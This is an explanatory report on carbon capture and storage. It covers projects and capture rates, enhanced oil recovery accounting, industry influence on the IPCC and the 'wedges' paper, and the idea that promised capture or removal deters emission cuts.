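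Krevor also compares the amount stored in 2023 with the emissions avoided by all the renewable energy produced in Australia or Italy that year. Climate Analytics' *COP31’s ‘fantasy’ CCS target can’t blur clean energy reality* calculates that wind and solar power worldwide avoided 4.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, at least 65 times as much as carbon capture, even if every capture plant ran at full capacity. The two comparisons are compatible, since neither country is a large part of the world's electricity system. The global one is a better guide to which technology has been cutting emissions, though the figure for wind and solar depends on which fuels they are assumed to replace.

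Cost explains much of the gap. Climate Analytics reports that solar power became 89% cheaper between 2010 and 2025, and onshore wind 71% cheaper. It contrasts this with a 2023 study that found no cost reduction in any part of a CCS system over 40 years. Krevor expects costs to fall as companies build more plants, as happened with other technologies, but they have not fallen yet, despite the oil industry's half century of handling CO2.

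### Projects under construction and projects on paper

The IEA lists 93.7 million tonnes a year of capacity under construction and another 1,280 million tonnes in planning, which can mean as little as an early concept. These totals include both capture and storage projects, so a tonne that one company plans to capture and another plans to store can be counted twice. The IEA puts potential capacity for capture alone at around 425 million tonnes, and developers have pushed much of it back towards 2035. In 2010, the US Department of Energy predicted that at least five of its major projects would be running by 2016, but the programmes the GAO reviewed had produced only three working plants by 2021.

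Norway has moved furthest in storing CO2 without using it to produce oil. The Northern Lights project began injecting CO2 under the North Sea in 2025, and the IEA calls it the world's first dedicated storage hub. Ships bring it CO2 from separate customers, including a cement works at Brevik that captures about half of its emissions. Equinor, TotalEnergies and Shell own the hub, but the Norwegian government paid about 80% of the cost of its first phase, according to Norwegian SciTech News. A shortage of customers is now the main constraint. Equinor has scaled back some of its other storage plans, and the IEA warns that storage sites could be underused because too few factories have committed to capture.

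The **United Kingdom** has the most generous funding but no large project operating yet. The government has committed up to £21.7 billion over 25 years, three quarters of it from levies on consumers. The first two clusters of plants, in north-east England and around Liverpool Bay, should start in the late 2020s, and two more around 2030. The North Sea Transition Authority, the offshore regulator, gave the Liverpool Bay scheme its storage permits in April 2025 and opened a second licensing round that December.

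The guarantees have attracted bank lending. The IEA reports that carbon capture projects worldwide raised more than $15 billion in commercial loans over two years, about 85% of it in the United Kingdom. Lenders there rely on long-term contracts and on the state to carry the largest risks. Even so, developers cancelled several British hydrogen projects, and at the end of 2025 BP left a hydrogen scheme on Teesside, which a data centre may replace.

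In the **United States** the federal government has withdrawn large grants for engineering studies, and several projects have stalled. A tax credit of $85 for each tonne stored covers the cost at ethanol and fertiliser plants, where the CO2 is already concentrated, but usually not at power stations, cement works or steelworks. Local opposition has also held up pipelines. Hiar (2026), in *World's largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026*, reported in August that Occidental Petroleum's direct air capture plant in West Texas would open about two years late.

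Canada has tied its largest planned capture project, Pathways, which is for the oil sands industry, to more oil production. In November 2026 the Government of Alberta's *Leading the world on carbon capture and storage* (2026) announced, as part of a package for Pathways, earlier payments from a scheme that covers 12% of a project's capital costs. The province says the investment should support millions of barrels of new production, and it aims to double its oil output by 2035.

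A draft text at the UN's COP31 climate conference in November 2026 proposed a target of capturing 2.5 billion tonnes a year by 2035, which Climate Analytics calculates is 40 times present capacity. The conference ended without agreement on its main pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

### How much of the CO2 the plants capture

People who disagree about capture rates are often using different denominators. Petra Nova's operators reported a rate of over 90%, which was correct for the exhaust that entered the solvent plant. But only a little over a third of one coal unit's exhaust went there, so the plant caught roughly a third of the unit's CO2. It captured about 83% of its annual target. A separate gas turbine powered the equipment, and its emissions were not captured. Each figure is defensible, but only the share of the whole unit's emissions, less the turbine's, measures the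 climate benefit.

The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a think tank critical of carbon capture, published the best-known set of low figures in 2023. It grouped public data on 16 projects by industry. The highest capture rate was 80% for hydrogen and 17% for steel, compared with the 90% or 95% that governments and engineers usually aim for.

The coal power group contains only Boundary Dam and Petra Nova, and the steel group contains only one works, in Abu Dhabi. That works captures CO2 from only one step of iron-making, so the 17% figure makes sense only as a share of the whole site's emissions. It reflects what the owner chose to treat more than any failure of the equipment. IEEFA's earlier review, from 2022, instead compared the tonnes captured with each plant's design capacity, and by that measure Boundary Dam fell short by about half. IEEFA's figures are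 good evidence of what existing projects achieve, but they are a poor guide to what a new plant could achieve if its owner had to treat all the exhaust.

Gorgon, a gas export project that Chevron runs in Western Australia, missed its target for a different reason. The gas field contains a lot of CO2, which Chevron must separate before it can liquefy the gas. The state government approved the project on condition that Chevron inject at least 80% of this CO2, averaged over five years. Exports began in 2016, but Chevron vented the CO2 until injection started in 2019. In the year to June 2024 it injected about 1.6 million tonnes, roughly 30% of what it had separated.

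The separation at Gorgon works, but storage has been limited because Chevron has to pump water out of the rock to make room for the CO2, and the wells for this water have clogged. A project can therefore capture nearly all its CO2 and still release most of it. The 80% condition also excludes emissions from the fuel Chevron burns to run the site, and the much larger emissions from customers burning the gas.

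Some projects have better records. Equinor has stored CO2 beneath the seabed at Norway's Sleipner gas field since 1996, originally to avoid a Norwegian tax on offshore emissions. Shell's Quest project in Alberta has captured about 1 million tonnes of CO2 a year from hydrogen production since 2015. The campaign group Global Witness objected that this was only about half of the hydrogen plant's CO2, because Shell had designed Quest to treat the process gas and not the furnace exhaust. That is a fair criticism of Quest as a clean way to make hydrogen, but the equipment has captured close to the amount Shell planned.

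Technology Centre Mongstad, a Norwegian test site, has captured about 98% of the CO2 in exhaust from a gas-fired power plant. The newest coal plants in China are designed for capture rates above 90%, including one in Gansu that started up in 2025 and can capture 1.5 million tonnes a year. High rates are technically possible, but no power station on record has sustained one on its entire exhaust year after year.

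Even a high capture rate at the chimney does not include emissions from producing and transporting the fuel. Gabbatiss cites an analysis by Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, of the gas power station with carbon capture planned for Teesside. Carbon Tracker found that the station could cut emissions over the fuel's whole life by about three quarters compared with an ordinary gas plant. If the station burned imported gas with high emissions from leaks and processing, the cut could be as small as a quarter.

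### Counting the oil from enhanced oil recovery

Most captured CO2 is injected into oil fields to extract more oil, so the climate benefit of carbon capture today depends heavily on how much of that extra oil displaces other oil. The extra supply lowers the oil price slightly, which leads other producers to pump less and drivers to buy more. Economists disagree about how much of the extra oil displaces other oil and how much adds to the total, since this depends on how strongly producers and drivers respond to the price.

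The other important quantity is how much CO2 an operator injects for each barrel. In American fields it has typically been between 0.3 and 0.6 tonnes. Suppose that producing, refining and burning a barrel emits 0.5 tonnes of CO2, whichever field it comes from. For each tonne injected, the change in emissions is then:

*−1 tonne + (barrels recovered per tonne × 0.5 tonnes × share of the oil that adds to total consumption)*

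An operator who injects 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per barrel recovers two barrels for each tonne. If half of that oil adds to consumption and each barrel emits 0.5 tonnes, emissions change by −1 + (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), or −0.5 tonnes, per tonne injected. The table shows other cases.

| CO2 injected per barrel | All the oil displaces other oil | Half adds to consumption | All adds to consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
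| 0.3 tonnes | −1.0 tonnes | −0.2 tonnes | +0.7 tonnes |
| 0.5 tonnes | −1.0 tonnes | −0.5 tonnes | 0 |
| 0.6 tonnes | −1.0 tonnes | −0.6 tonnes | −0.2 tonnes |

This sum applies only if all the CO2 stays underground and would otherwise have gone into the air, and it leaves out the fuel needed for capture. American oil companies have also used CO2 drilled from natural deposits for decades. That gas was already underground, so the −1 disappears and the net effect can never be a reduction.

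A company that pays for CO2 wants as much oil as possible from each tonne, which moves it towards the top row of the table. Governments could counter this by paying more for storage than for oil recovery, as the US tax credit once did. Since a 2025 change in the law, new projects of both kinds receive the same $85 a tonne, and the oil producer can also sell the oil.

### The IEA's smaller role for capture at power stations

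Each year the IEA publishes a scenario describing one way to reach net zero by 2050, rather than a forecast. The 2021 edition included about 400 gigawatts of coal and gas plants with carbon capture in 2050, and the 2025 edition included about 240. Gabbatiss attributes the cut to companies having built very few such plants, and to wind and solar power becoming so cheap that running coal or gas plants is less attractive. In the 2025 edition, most of the CO2 captured in 2050 comes from heavy industry, with cement, steel and chemicals making up 60%.

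The Climate Change Committee, which advises the UK government, has also lowered its recommended carbon capture capacity, though by less. Its figure for power and industry fell from 46 to 41 million tonnes a year between its last two major reports. Its carbon capture specialist explained that the committee now saw more ways to cut emissions in other sectors than it had five years earlier. The committee still sees no route to net zero without carbon capture.

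Developers' plans have not followed the IEA's scenario. Heavy industry accounts for less than 10% of announced capacity, according to Gabbatiss. The Global CCS Institute's 2026 report puts the potential of power and heat projects at 160 million tonnes a year and that of cement and lime projects at 42 million. It attributes the first figure to stronger commitments to capture at gas-fired stations. Some of the interest in gas with capture comes from data centres that want constant, low-emission electricity, but the IEA finds that high costs still hold such projects back.

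## The argument that carbon capture defers the move away from fossil fuels

Critics say that carbon capture performs badly and delays the replacement of fossil fuels. *The Carbon Capture Mirage* (2025), by the campaign group Food & Water Watch, argues, for example, that because CCS is presented as fitting the present energy system, investment in fossil fuels continues and climate action is postponed, even as the installation dates keep slipping. *Carbon Captured*, an investigative series by ProPublica and the climate news outlet Drilled, says the belief that climate change can be solved without drastic cuts in fossil fuel use has delayed emission cuts "by decades".

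The argument has four premises:

1. The prospect of capture makes continued fossil fuel use look compatible with climate goals.
2. This weakens the pressure to replace fossil fuels.
3. Capture then arrives late, works only in part or never arrives.
4. The plants that companies build or keep open in the meantime add to carbon lock-in.

Letters and interviews can show what people hoped carbon capture would make possible, and operating records can show whether the capture took place. It is harder to establish whether the prospect of capture weakened the pressure to move away from fossil fuels, because that depends on what governments would have done if nobody had offered them capture.

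### The IPCC's 2005 report

Carbon capture gained much of its scientific standing from a 2005 IPCC special report. Narita (2010), in *Managing uncertainties*, reconstructed its history from documents and ten interviews. The idea came up at a UN workshop in 2000, where delegates discussed capture as a way to reduce the losses that climate policy might cause fossil fuel producers. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Australia and Canada, all with large coal or oil interests, wanted the IPCC to assess the technology in detail.

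Bert Metz, who co-chaired the IPCC working group responsible, agreed to the report partly because carbon capture was compatible with fossil fuels. Fossil fuel exporters were resisting climate action, and Metz thought capture might break the stalemate because it "would enable to continue [using] fossil fuels while solving climate problems".

In most scenarios in the IPCC's summary for governments, *Carbon Dioxide Capture and Storage* (2005), capture supplied 15–55% of the world's emission cuts up to 2100, and including it lowered the cost of stabilising CO2 by 30% or more. The summary described its fit with "most current energy infrastructures" as a competitive advantage. It also acknowledged that only three industrial-scale storage projects existed and that nobody had yet applied carbon capture and storage to a large power station, the use that contributed most in the models.

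The most disputed finding was about leakage. The chapter's authors judged that well-chosen and well-managed storage sites were very likely to keep more than 99% of their CO2 for 100 years, and likely to do so for 1,000 years. They had no long record to work from, so they answered an anonymous questionnaire and took the most representative numbers. Worth, Westervelt and Stone (2026), in *How a Secret Vote by U.N. Scientists Legitimized Carbon Capture*, criticise the finding for lacking empirical support. One scientist conceded to them: "It’s not the hard science that you would prefer, obviously."

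Polling experts anonymously is a standard method when measurements are missing, and Narita had described this poll in print 16 years before the investigation. Gabriela von Goerne, a Greenpeace geologist who worked on the chapter, disliked the poll and feared that supporters of capture would quote the result everywhere. She still called the whole volume a "good report", partly because its cost estimates helped her argue against capture.

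Narita found no outright political manipulation, although the IPCC's managers pressed the authors for usable numbers, and the team, mostly geologists, may have been inclined to optimism. Since then, projects have failed mostly because of cost, faulty equipment or, at Gorgon, clogged wells, rather than leakage. Two decades of storage cannot confirm a 1,000-year forecast, but that forecast has so far been more accurate than the expectation that power companies would build the plants.

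Governments then negotiated the summary line by line. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–28 September 2005* (2005), Saudi Arabia, Australia and the United States wanted it to say that capture is a way to cut emissions, while France, Germany and others preferred "could be". The final text calls it "an option in the portfolio of mitigation actions". Delegates dropped a section on public perception at the United States' request and added one on gaps in knowledge at Austria's.

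A few days later Germany suggested a similar special report on renewable energy and energy efficiency. Many countries supported the idea but Saudi Arabia opposed it, and the IPCC's chair postponed the report for lack of time and staff. The IPCC published its special report on renewables in 2011, six years after the one on carbon capture.

### BP and the "wedges" paper

Robert Socolow and Stephen Pacala of Princeton University gave another influential account of how fossil fuels could fit into climate policy. Their 2004 article in the journal *Science*, known as "Wedges", divided the task of holding emissions level for fifty years into equal pieces. Each would avoid a billion tonnes of carbon (about 3.7 billion tonnes of CO2) a year by mid-century. The world needed seven pieces, and the article offered 15 to choose from. Three of the 15 involved carbon capture, including one that would fit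 it to 800 gigawatts of coal power stations.

The oil company BP paid for the research programme behind the article. Drilled and ProPublica report that BP committed about $15 million in 2000 and had given more than $56 million by 2025, when its funding was due to end. John Browne, BP's chief executive, suggested the word "wedges". His climate adviser, Chris Mottershead, commented on drafts and rewrote one, and several of the edits remained. After the researchers submitted the article, Mottershead told Socolow that the article's target would let fossil fuels supply about half of the world's primary energy. He called this "THE key piece of the framework for politicians and business".

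Socolow and Pacala reply that BP had no control over the science. They rejected a passage in which Mottershead called climate science "provisional", and they turned down BP's proposal to put its brand on the article. Pacala says they would have made the changes they kept anyway. They also point out that the success of wind and solar power was far from obvious in 2004. But the article described all 15 options as "already deployed at an industrial scale", and Pacala concedes that this was a "communications compromise" for carbon capture. Industry was using the components but had not yet combined them in this way.

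The correspondence is good evidence that BP valued the article for leaving room for oil and gas, but weaker evidence that BP changed the conclusions, since Socolow was already promoting hydrogen from fossil fuels with carbon capture at a government workshop in 1997. BP did not have to change them, because it had considered proposals from several universities and chosen researchers whose ideas suited it. It then publicised their work. Socolow says the article would probably never have existed without BP's money, and agrees that the money probably depended on support for a continuing role for fossil fuels. When the two sides renewed the funding for 2016–2020, they described the programme's purpose as inventing "a future where the fossil fuel industries have not disappeared".

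The climate scientist Ken Caldeira and colleagues complained in 2013 that the article had made the solution "seem easy". That criticism applies to more than carbon capture, because a government could have picked seven of the 12 options that did not involve capture, which included wind and solar power, nuclear power and more efficient cars.

### What oil companies wrote in private

Internal company papers are more direct evidence of what the industry wanted from carbon capture. Democratic staff in the US Congress obtained many of them under subpoena from BP, Shell, ExxonMobil, Chevron and two lobby groups. House Oversight Committee Democrats and Senate Budget Committee (2024) published the findings of the nearly three-year investigation. DeSmog's *Big Oil’s Been Secretly Validating Critics’ Concerns about Carbon Capture* (2023) had already drawn on earlier releases, which include a BP text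 on using capture to "enable the full use of fossil fuels across the energy transition and beyond".

In the later papers, the journalist Westervelt found an ExxonMobil forecast that was much more pessimistic about carbon capture than the industry's advertising. Shell published a scenario in 2018 with more than 2,500 large capture facilities in 2050. ExxonMobil compared this with its own forecast that year, which expected between 250 and 500. At the time, the company was sponsoring public radio and presenting itself as a believer in the critical role of carbon capture. In 2019, its executives asked the makers of a children's video series to play down the idea that capturing carbon is difficult.

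ExxonMobil answered that a single scenario from six years earlier does not represent its business outlook, which changes with market conditions. The Hill's *Senate, House Dems* reports that several of the companies and groups named disputed the congressional account. Shell's spokesperson said the documents at issue were a handful of the nearly 90,000 supplied to the committee. Staff of one party did select the documents, and they were building a case. Still, BP's phrase is hard to read any other way, and it fits what Metz and Socolow openly said about capture. ExxonMobil's low forecast is more ambiguous, because a company can believe a technology works and still expect few governments to pay for it.

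### The word "unabated" in UN agreements

Since 2021, UN climate agreements have allowed for fossil fuels with carbon capture by using the word "unabated". In Glasgow that year, governments agreed to speed up efforts towards a "phasedown of unabated coal power". They repeated this in Dubai in 2023 and put carbon capture on a list of technologies to accelerate, particularly for industries whose emissions are hard to cut.

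Neither agreement defines "unabated". The IPCC's 2022 report counted fossil fuel use as unabated if it went ahead without substantial cuts to its emissions over the whole life cycle, and gave capturing 90% or more of a power station's emissions as an example of a sufficient cut. But that definition does not bind governments, so one could call a coal station with 50% capture "abated" and claim to be keeping the agreement.

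The wording also had advantages for the climate. No earlier decision of these conferences had singled out coal power for reduction, and the qualifier made that easier for coal-burning countries to accept. The Dubai agreement also calls for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", with no exception for capture. Few coal plants have capture, so "unabated coal" currently means nearly all coal power. The loophole matters more for future plants, because a government can approve one today and call it abated based on equipment that the owner may never install.

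### Whether the pressure for replacement weakened

American policy offers some support for the claim that the prospect of carbon capture relieved the pressure on coal. In 2007 Socolow told a Senate committee that coal plants should receive tax credits only if they used capture. According to Drilled and ProPublica, Congress created a large capture subsidy a year later but did not require coal plants to adopt the technology.

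Something similar happened when the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed rules that would have made power stations use capture or achieve an equivalent cut in emissions. Westervelt reports that ExxonMobil asked the agency to lower the required capture rate from 95% to 75%. David Schlissel, an analyst at IEEFA, recalls many oil companies and utilities commenting that the technology was unproven. A company can support subsidies for a young technology and oppose making it compulsory without contradicting itself. Even so, the owner of an old coal station can cite capture as the future of coal and its immaturity as a reason not to install it yet.

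Metz and Socolow would answer that capture created pressure where there had been none. Socolow valued it because it "brings the oil industry to the table". Saudi Arabia supported the 2005 report, as Metz had hoped, but its support for capture did not lead it to support phasing out fossil fuels. Common Dreams (2021) carried an analysis of leaked government comments on a later IPCC draft, in which Saudi Arabia, Australia and the oil exporters' organisation OPEC asked the authors to weaken or delete the conclusion that the world must rapidly phase out fossil fuels, and pressed for a bigger role for capture. IPCC authors must answer such comments but need not accept them.

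This evidence does not measure how much delay carbon capture caused. Before oil companies took up capture, they fought climate policy through a lobby group called the Global Climate Coalition, which BP left in the 1990s. Coal was cheap, demand for electricity was growing quickly in Asia, and solar panels cost many times what they do now. Without the promise of capture, coal plants might have closed sooner, or countries might have burned the same amount of coal and justified it another way. ProPublica's figure of "decades" is best read as a judgement about influence, because the letters and funding records behind it cannot show what governments would otherwise have done.

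### When capture is promised but not built

The evidence that capture came late is much firmer. Drilled and ProPublica compared the IEA's past scenarios with what companies built. In the agency's 2008 scenario for avoiding dangerous warming, the world would be burying about 1.6 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2025, about 26 times the capacity of all the capture projects running in early 2026, including those that serve oil fields. Since 1996 companies have opened 12 large projects for permanent storage without oil recovery and scrapped plans for another 12.

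The IEA replies that its scenarios explore policy choices and do not predict what companies will build. It also attributes the lag in carbon capture to a lack of the kind of policy support that solar power received, especially in China. That explanation may be right, but it does not strengthen a coal plant owner's case for staying open on the assumption that somebody will pay for capture.

Lina Lefstad, a social scientist who studies carbon capture, has pointed out a problem with the claim that the fossil fuel industry promotes the technology for its own gain. If companies stood to profit from capture, they would presumably have built more of it. Critics answer that promising capture can delay change even if nobody builds it. Capture equipment is expensive for a power company and produces no additional electricity. If a promise is enough to keep a plant's permit, the company gains most by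 promising capture and postponing construction.

That answer is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because critics could blame capture for prolonging fossil fuel use whether or not companies build it. Checking whether a promise of capture changed particular decisions avoids this problem. Gorgon is close to a clear case, since its approval depended on burying CO2 and Chevron exported gas for about three years before injecting any CO2.

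In one British case, the prospect of later capture did not get a coal station built. In the late 2000s the power company E.ON wanted to build one at Kingsnorth in Kent and presented it as ready for capture to be added later. In April 2009 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, announced that new coal stations would have to capture part of their CO2 from the start. E.ON shelved Kingsnorth that autumn, blaming the recession, and no company has built a coal station in Britain since. The recession makes it hard to isolate the effect of the rule, but the episode suggests that a promise of future capture can delay the move away from fossil fuels only if the government accepts that promise.

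### How capture rate and lifetime decide the outcome

Even capture that works can do harm if it keeps a plant running long enough. For example, a coal plant might emit 3 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 a year without capture. If capture increases its fuel use by 25%, near the bottom of the 24–40% range that the IPCC gave in 2005 for ordinary coal plants, it produces 3.75 Mt a year. At a 65% capture rate, 1.31 Mt of that escapes, and at a 90% rate, 0.375 Mt escapes.

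Suppose the owner would close the plant in ten years without capture and replace it with wind and solar power, but would run it for 30 years with capture. The table compares total emissions from the chimney in the two cases.

| What the owner does | CO2 emitted over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Runs the plant for 10 years without capture, then closes it | 30 Mt |
| Runs it for 30 years with 90% capture | About 11 Mt |
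| Runs it for 30 years with 65% capture | About 39 Mt |
| Runs it for 10 years without capture, then 20 years with 90% capture | About 38 Mt |
| Runs it for 30 years, and the promised capture never arrives | 90 Mt |

A plant that emits *E* a year without capture emits *E × (1 + f) × (1 − c)* a year with it, where *f* is the additional share of fuel and *c* the capture rate. Over 30 years, these emissions total 30 Mt at a capture rate of about 73%. Above that rate, running the plant for longer still produces less CO2 than closing it early, provided the equipment works from the first day.

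If the capture equipment takes ten years to start, even a 90% capture rate loses its advantage over closing the plant early. By then the plant has already emitted 30 Mt, as much as it would have emitted before an early closure, and all its later emissions are additional.

A regulator deciding today also faces the chance that the owner never installs capture. If the plant will either run with 90% capture from the start or run for 30 years without any, allowing the longer life gives lower expected emissions than closure only when the chance of capture is above 76%. Only one of the US Department of Energy's eight coal projects went into operation. A proven design with secure funding should have better odds than one in eight, but a regulator would need strong evidence to put them above 76%.

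The result also depends on what replaces the plant. If a gas-fired power station without capture took over after ten years and emitted 1.3 Mt a year, it would add 26 Mt over the next 20 years. Early closure would then lead to 56 Mt in total, more than the coal plant with 65% capture would emit. If the coal plant would have run for 30 years in any case, every capture option in the table emits less than the 90 Mt it would have emitted without capture. Supporters of capture often compare it with one of these alternatives, while critics compare it with wind and solar power.

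Mark Jacobson, an engineer at Stanford University, told Westervelt that even if wind turbines supply the energy for capture, the same turbines would cut emissions more by replacing the coal plant. This is a good argument where the grid can use the wind power and another source covers calm days, but it has little bearing on a factory whose CO2 does not come from electricity.

### Cement, backup power and the British programme

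The argument about delay is weakest for cement, because no clean alternative is ready to replace a cement works fitted with capture. Many critics accept this. In Fortune's *Carbon storage challenged as climate change silver bullet by massive underground study* (2025), the researcher Koberle recommends capture for sectors that are hard to clean up, such as cement, but opposes using it to extend the life of power plants. Jessie Stolark, who directs the industry-backed Carbon Capture Coalition, calls the technology "not optional" but adds that other ways of cutting emissions must accompany it.

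Supporters also argue that the oil and gas industry has the skills needed to store CO2. The IPCC noted in 2005 that storing CO2 underground uses much of the same drilling, injection and modelling technology as oil and gas production. This is a good reason to hire oil engineers and to let oil companies store other firms' CO2, as they do at Northern Lights in Norway, but a poor one to keep producing oil, since a company can run a storage site without an oil field.

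Gas power stations are the hardest case. Stuart Haszeldine, a geologist at the University of Edinburgh and a long-standing advocate of CCS, defends gas with capture as backup for when wind and solar output is low. Batteries can cover a few hours, but a windless week in winter requires a source that can run for days. The alternatives to gas with capture include hydrogen, long-distance cables and gas without capture, which is what Britain mostly uses now.

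Using gas stations only as backup makes lock-in less of a worry but makes capture more expensive per tonne of CO2. A one-gigawatt gas station produces roughly 2.8 Mt of CO2 a year if it runs 90% of the time, and about 0.3 Mt if it runs 10% of the time. The capture equipment costs about the same to build in both cases, but at the backup station it captures only a ninth as much CO2.

The argument has become a practical dispute in Britain, where one of the first projects in the government's £21.7 billion carbon capture programme is a new gas-fired power station with capture on Teesside. In 2024 a group of scientists and campaigners asked Miliband, again energy secretary, to pause support for gas power and gas-based hydrogen with capture. They warned that such plants would tie Britain to fossil fuels well past 2050. In early 2025 a parliamentary spending committee criticised the programme for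 risking large sums on an unproven technology. Much of the disagreement is about emissions from leaks and processing in the gas supply, which could cancel much of the station's benefit.

The government has tried to limit the lock-in through the station's contract. The contract pays the owner for keeping the plant and its capture equipment available, whether or not the plant is generating. A further payment makes the plant cheaper to run than gas stations without capture, but wind, solar and nuclear power are still meant to be used first. If this works, the station will mainly displace power from dirtier gas stations. The contract cannot stop the station from weakening the case for other kinds of backup, because a government that has already paid for a gas plant has less reason to pay for long-term energy storage as well.

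### Estimates for the whole world

In 2023, the research group Climate Analytics calculated that heavy reliance on carbon capture across the global energy system could release an additional 86 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 2020 and 2050, about as much as two years of the world's present CO2 emissions.

The figure rests on two pessimistic assumptions, that plants capture 50% of their CO2 instead of 95% and that producers fail to cut methane leaks from gas and coal production. A 50% rate is close to Boundary Dam's record but well below what engineers design for. At a 95% rate with little leakage, most of the additional emissions would disappear. The 86 billion tonnes are therefore an estimate of the additional emissions if the world relies on capture and it performs badly, not of how much the promise of capture has slowed the replacement of fossil fuels.

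Bacilieri, Black and Way, at the University of Oxford, compared the costs of different paths to net zero around 2050. On the high-CCS paths, the world captures about half as much CO2 in 2050 as it emits today, and on the low-CCS paths about a tenth. They found that a high-CCS path would cost at least $30 trillion more than a low-CCS path by 2050, or roughly $1 trillion a year. They expect renewable energy to keep getting cheaper and capture not to, as in the past 40 years of cost data, so a breakthrough in capture would narrow the gap.

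The Oxford comparison assumes that capture works as planned on both kinds of path, so critics can cite it without having to show that capture underperforms. Capture at power stations can be a poor choice even when it performs well, if replacing the stations costs less. The low-CCS paths still require capturing about 4 billion tonnes a year by 2050, more than 60 times what today's plants could capture at full capacity.

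## Mitigation deterrence: definition, forms and estimated size

Nobody knows what governments would have done without the promise of carbon capture or planned carbon removal. *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies* (Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield, 2018) defines mitigation deterrence as the "prospect of reduced or delayed mitigation" resulting from the "introduction or consideration of another climate intervention". Mitigation here mainly means cutting emissions.

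### What the definition covers

Under this definition, considering a measure can be enough to deter mitigation. A government might postpone a coal phase-out because its advisers have modelled future carbon removal, before anyone has built a machine to do it. *Beyond ‘doing both’* (2026), an article on how companies and governments talk about carbon removal, also warns that merely expecting removal can delay emissions cuts before much investment has taken place.

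The size of the effect is the difference between the emissions cuts that happen and those that would have happened if nobody had considered the measure. Suppose a country aims to cut 60 million tonnes of CO2 a year by 2035. Planning disputes hold up its wind farms, so without any talk of removal it would have managed 50 million. Then a ministry publishes a plan for removal in the 2040s, parliament relaxes a rule on home heating, and the country manages only 40 million. Of the 20 million tonnes by which it misses its target, 10 million are due to deterrence and 10 million to the planning disputes. A missed target is therefore not in itself evidence of deterrence.

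Markusson and colleagues chose the word "prospect" over "outcome" because people may still be able to prevent the deterrence. They also apply the term "mitigation deterrence" to measures other than removal. In the 1990s, many people feared that preparing for a warmer climate would undermine efforts to limit warming. Even a promise of new clean energy technology can deter mitigation if it delays wind farms that companies could build today.

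McLaren had used the term in a 2016 article on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. As Markusson and colleagues summarise it, the article described deterrence as both likely and harmful when decision makers overestimate how well the new measure can replace emission cuts, or when they have goals besides the climate that the measure does not serve. Reflecting sunlight is a poor replacement for cuts because the CO2 stays in the air. Carbon removal is a closer replacement, but a forest that stores carbon can burn down, and a machine that captures CO2 in the desert does not clean the air for people who live beside a busy road.

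### When replacing a cut with removal makes sense

Mitigation deterrence can be harmless. Suppose a factory's last tonne of CO2 costs $400 to cut, and a removal company will take a tonne out of the air for $250. Buying the removal saves $150 and leaves the same amount of CO2 in the air as making the cut would. The 2018 definition still covers this case because the factory skipped a cut. Skipping it does harm if the removal fails.

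The comparison also depends on the risk that the removal fails. Suppose the factory pays in advance, and each tonne left in the air does $500 of damage. The removal then costs $250 plus, on average, $500 times the chance of failure. It beats the $400 cut only if the chance of failure is below 30%. A buyer can estimate that chance for a plant already running, but hardly for one that somebody might build in 2060.

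If the removal fails in 2060, the factory's owner cannot go back and cut the emissions it was meant to offset. McLaren therefore considers promises of removal more harmful than promises of nuclear fusion, which has long been described as decades away. Fusion would supply clean energy as soon as it worked, whereas removal is meant to make up for emissions that have already happened.

Policy also affects the outcome. *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* (Ampah, Jin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that carbon removal could prolong fossil fuel use or, alongside rapid emission cuts, help achieve net zero sooner.

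### Moral hazard, risk compensation and related ideas

Many writers call mitigation deterrence "moral hazard", a term from insurance. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* (Wagner and Merk, 2019) defines moral hazard as having no incentive to guard against a risk when one is protected from its consequences. Markusson and colleagues cite an example from the legal scholar Lin (2013), in which flood insurance encourages people to build on flood plains. Homeowners know the insurer will pay, and the insurer cannot monitor how careful each customer is. Insurers respond by making customers bear part of any loss.

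Carbon removal does not fit this pattern well. Usually no contract obliges anyone to remove the CO2, and if nobody does, much of the damage falls on people who did not emit it. Wagner and Merk call "moral hazard" a misnomer in the case of solar geoengineering and prefer "crowding out". They also say the older term makes any trade-off with emission cuts look like a moral failing, but they call the effect itself "clearly real".

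The best-known study of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, is about cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman examined the seat belts and other equipment that US rules had made compulsory in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman found that the actual death rate was about the same as the rate projected from earlier trends, which suggested that the rules had not reduced deaths. He argued that many drivers would have bought safety equipment anyway, and that drivers who felt safer took more risks. National figures over time suggested that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did, although a comparison between states did not show this pattern.

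Leon Robertson, who studied road injuries, disputed the result in 1977. He argued that Peltzman's statistical model was unreliable and that his data included vehicles the rules did not cover, such as motorcycles. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that had introduced seat belt laws at different times. They found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers put other people in more danger. Drivers may offset some of the benefit of a safety device, but the evidence that they offset all of it is weak.

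A minister who relaxes a heating rule because carbon removal is planned for 2060 is relying on equipment that hasn't been built, and will have left office long before anyone knows whether the plan worked. The minister therefore has less reason to be careful than a driver who speeds up because of a seat belt, since the driver already has the belt and bears much of the added risk. The emissions cuts that governments skip could exceed the removal ever delivered.

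Crowding out of funds is a narrower idea than Wagner and Merk's "crowding out". It happens when carbon removal takes money from emission cuts, as when a finance ministry with a fixed climate budget spends $100 million on air capture instead of insulating homes. If the money comes from a new tax or would otherwise have paid for roads, emission cuts lose no funding. Mitigation deterrence can also happen without any spending on removal.

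Greenwashing means presenting a company or product as better for the environment than it is. An oil company can do this without changing anyone's emissions if it would have sold the same amount of oil anyway. Conversely, an honest company can contribute to mitigation deterrence if it announces a realistic carbon removal project and politicians treat the project as a reason to do less to cut emissions.

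| Effect | Who acts | What they know | Is intent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral hazard in insurance | The insured person | That the insurer will pay and cannot see how careful they are | No |
| Risk compensation | The user of a safety device | That the activity feels safer, rightly or wrongly | No, and the user may not notice the change |
| Crowding out of funds | Whoever controls a limited budget | What else the money could buy | No |
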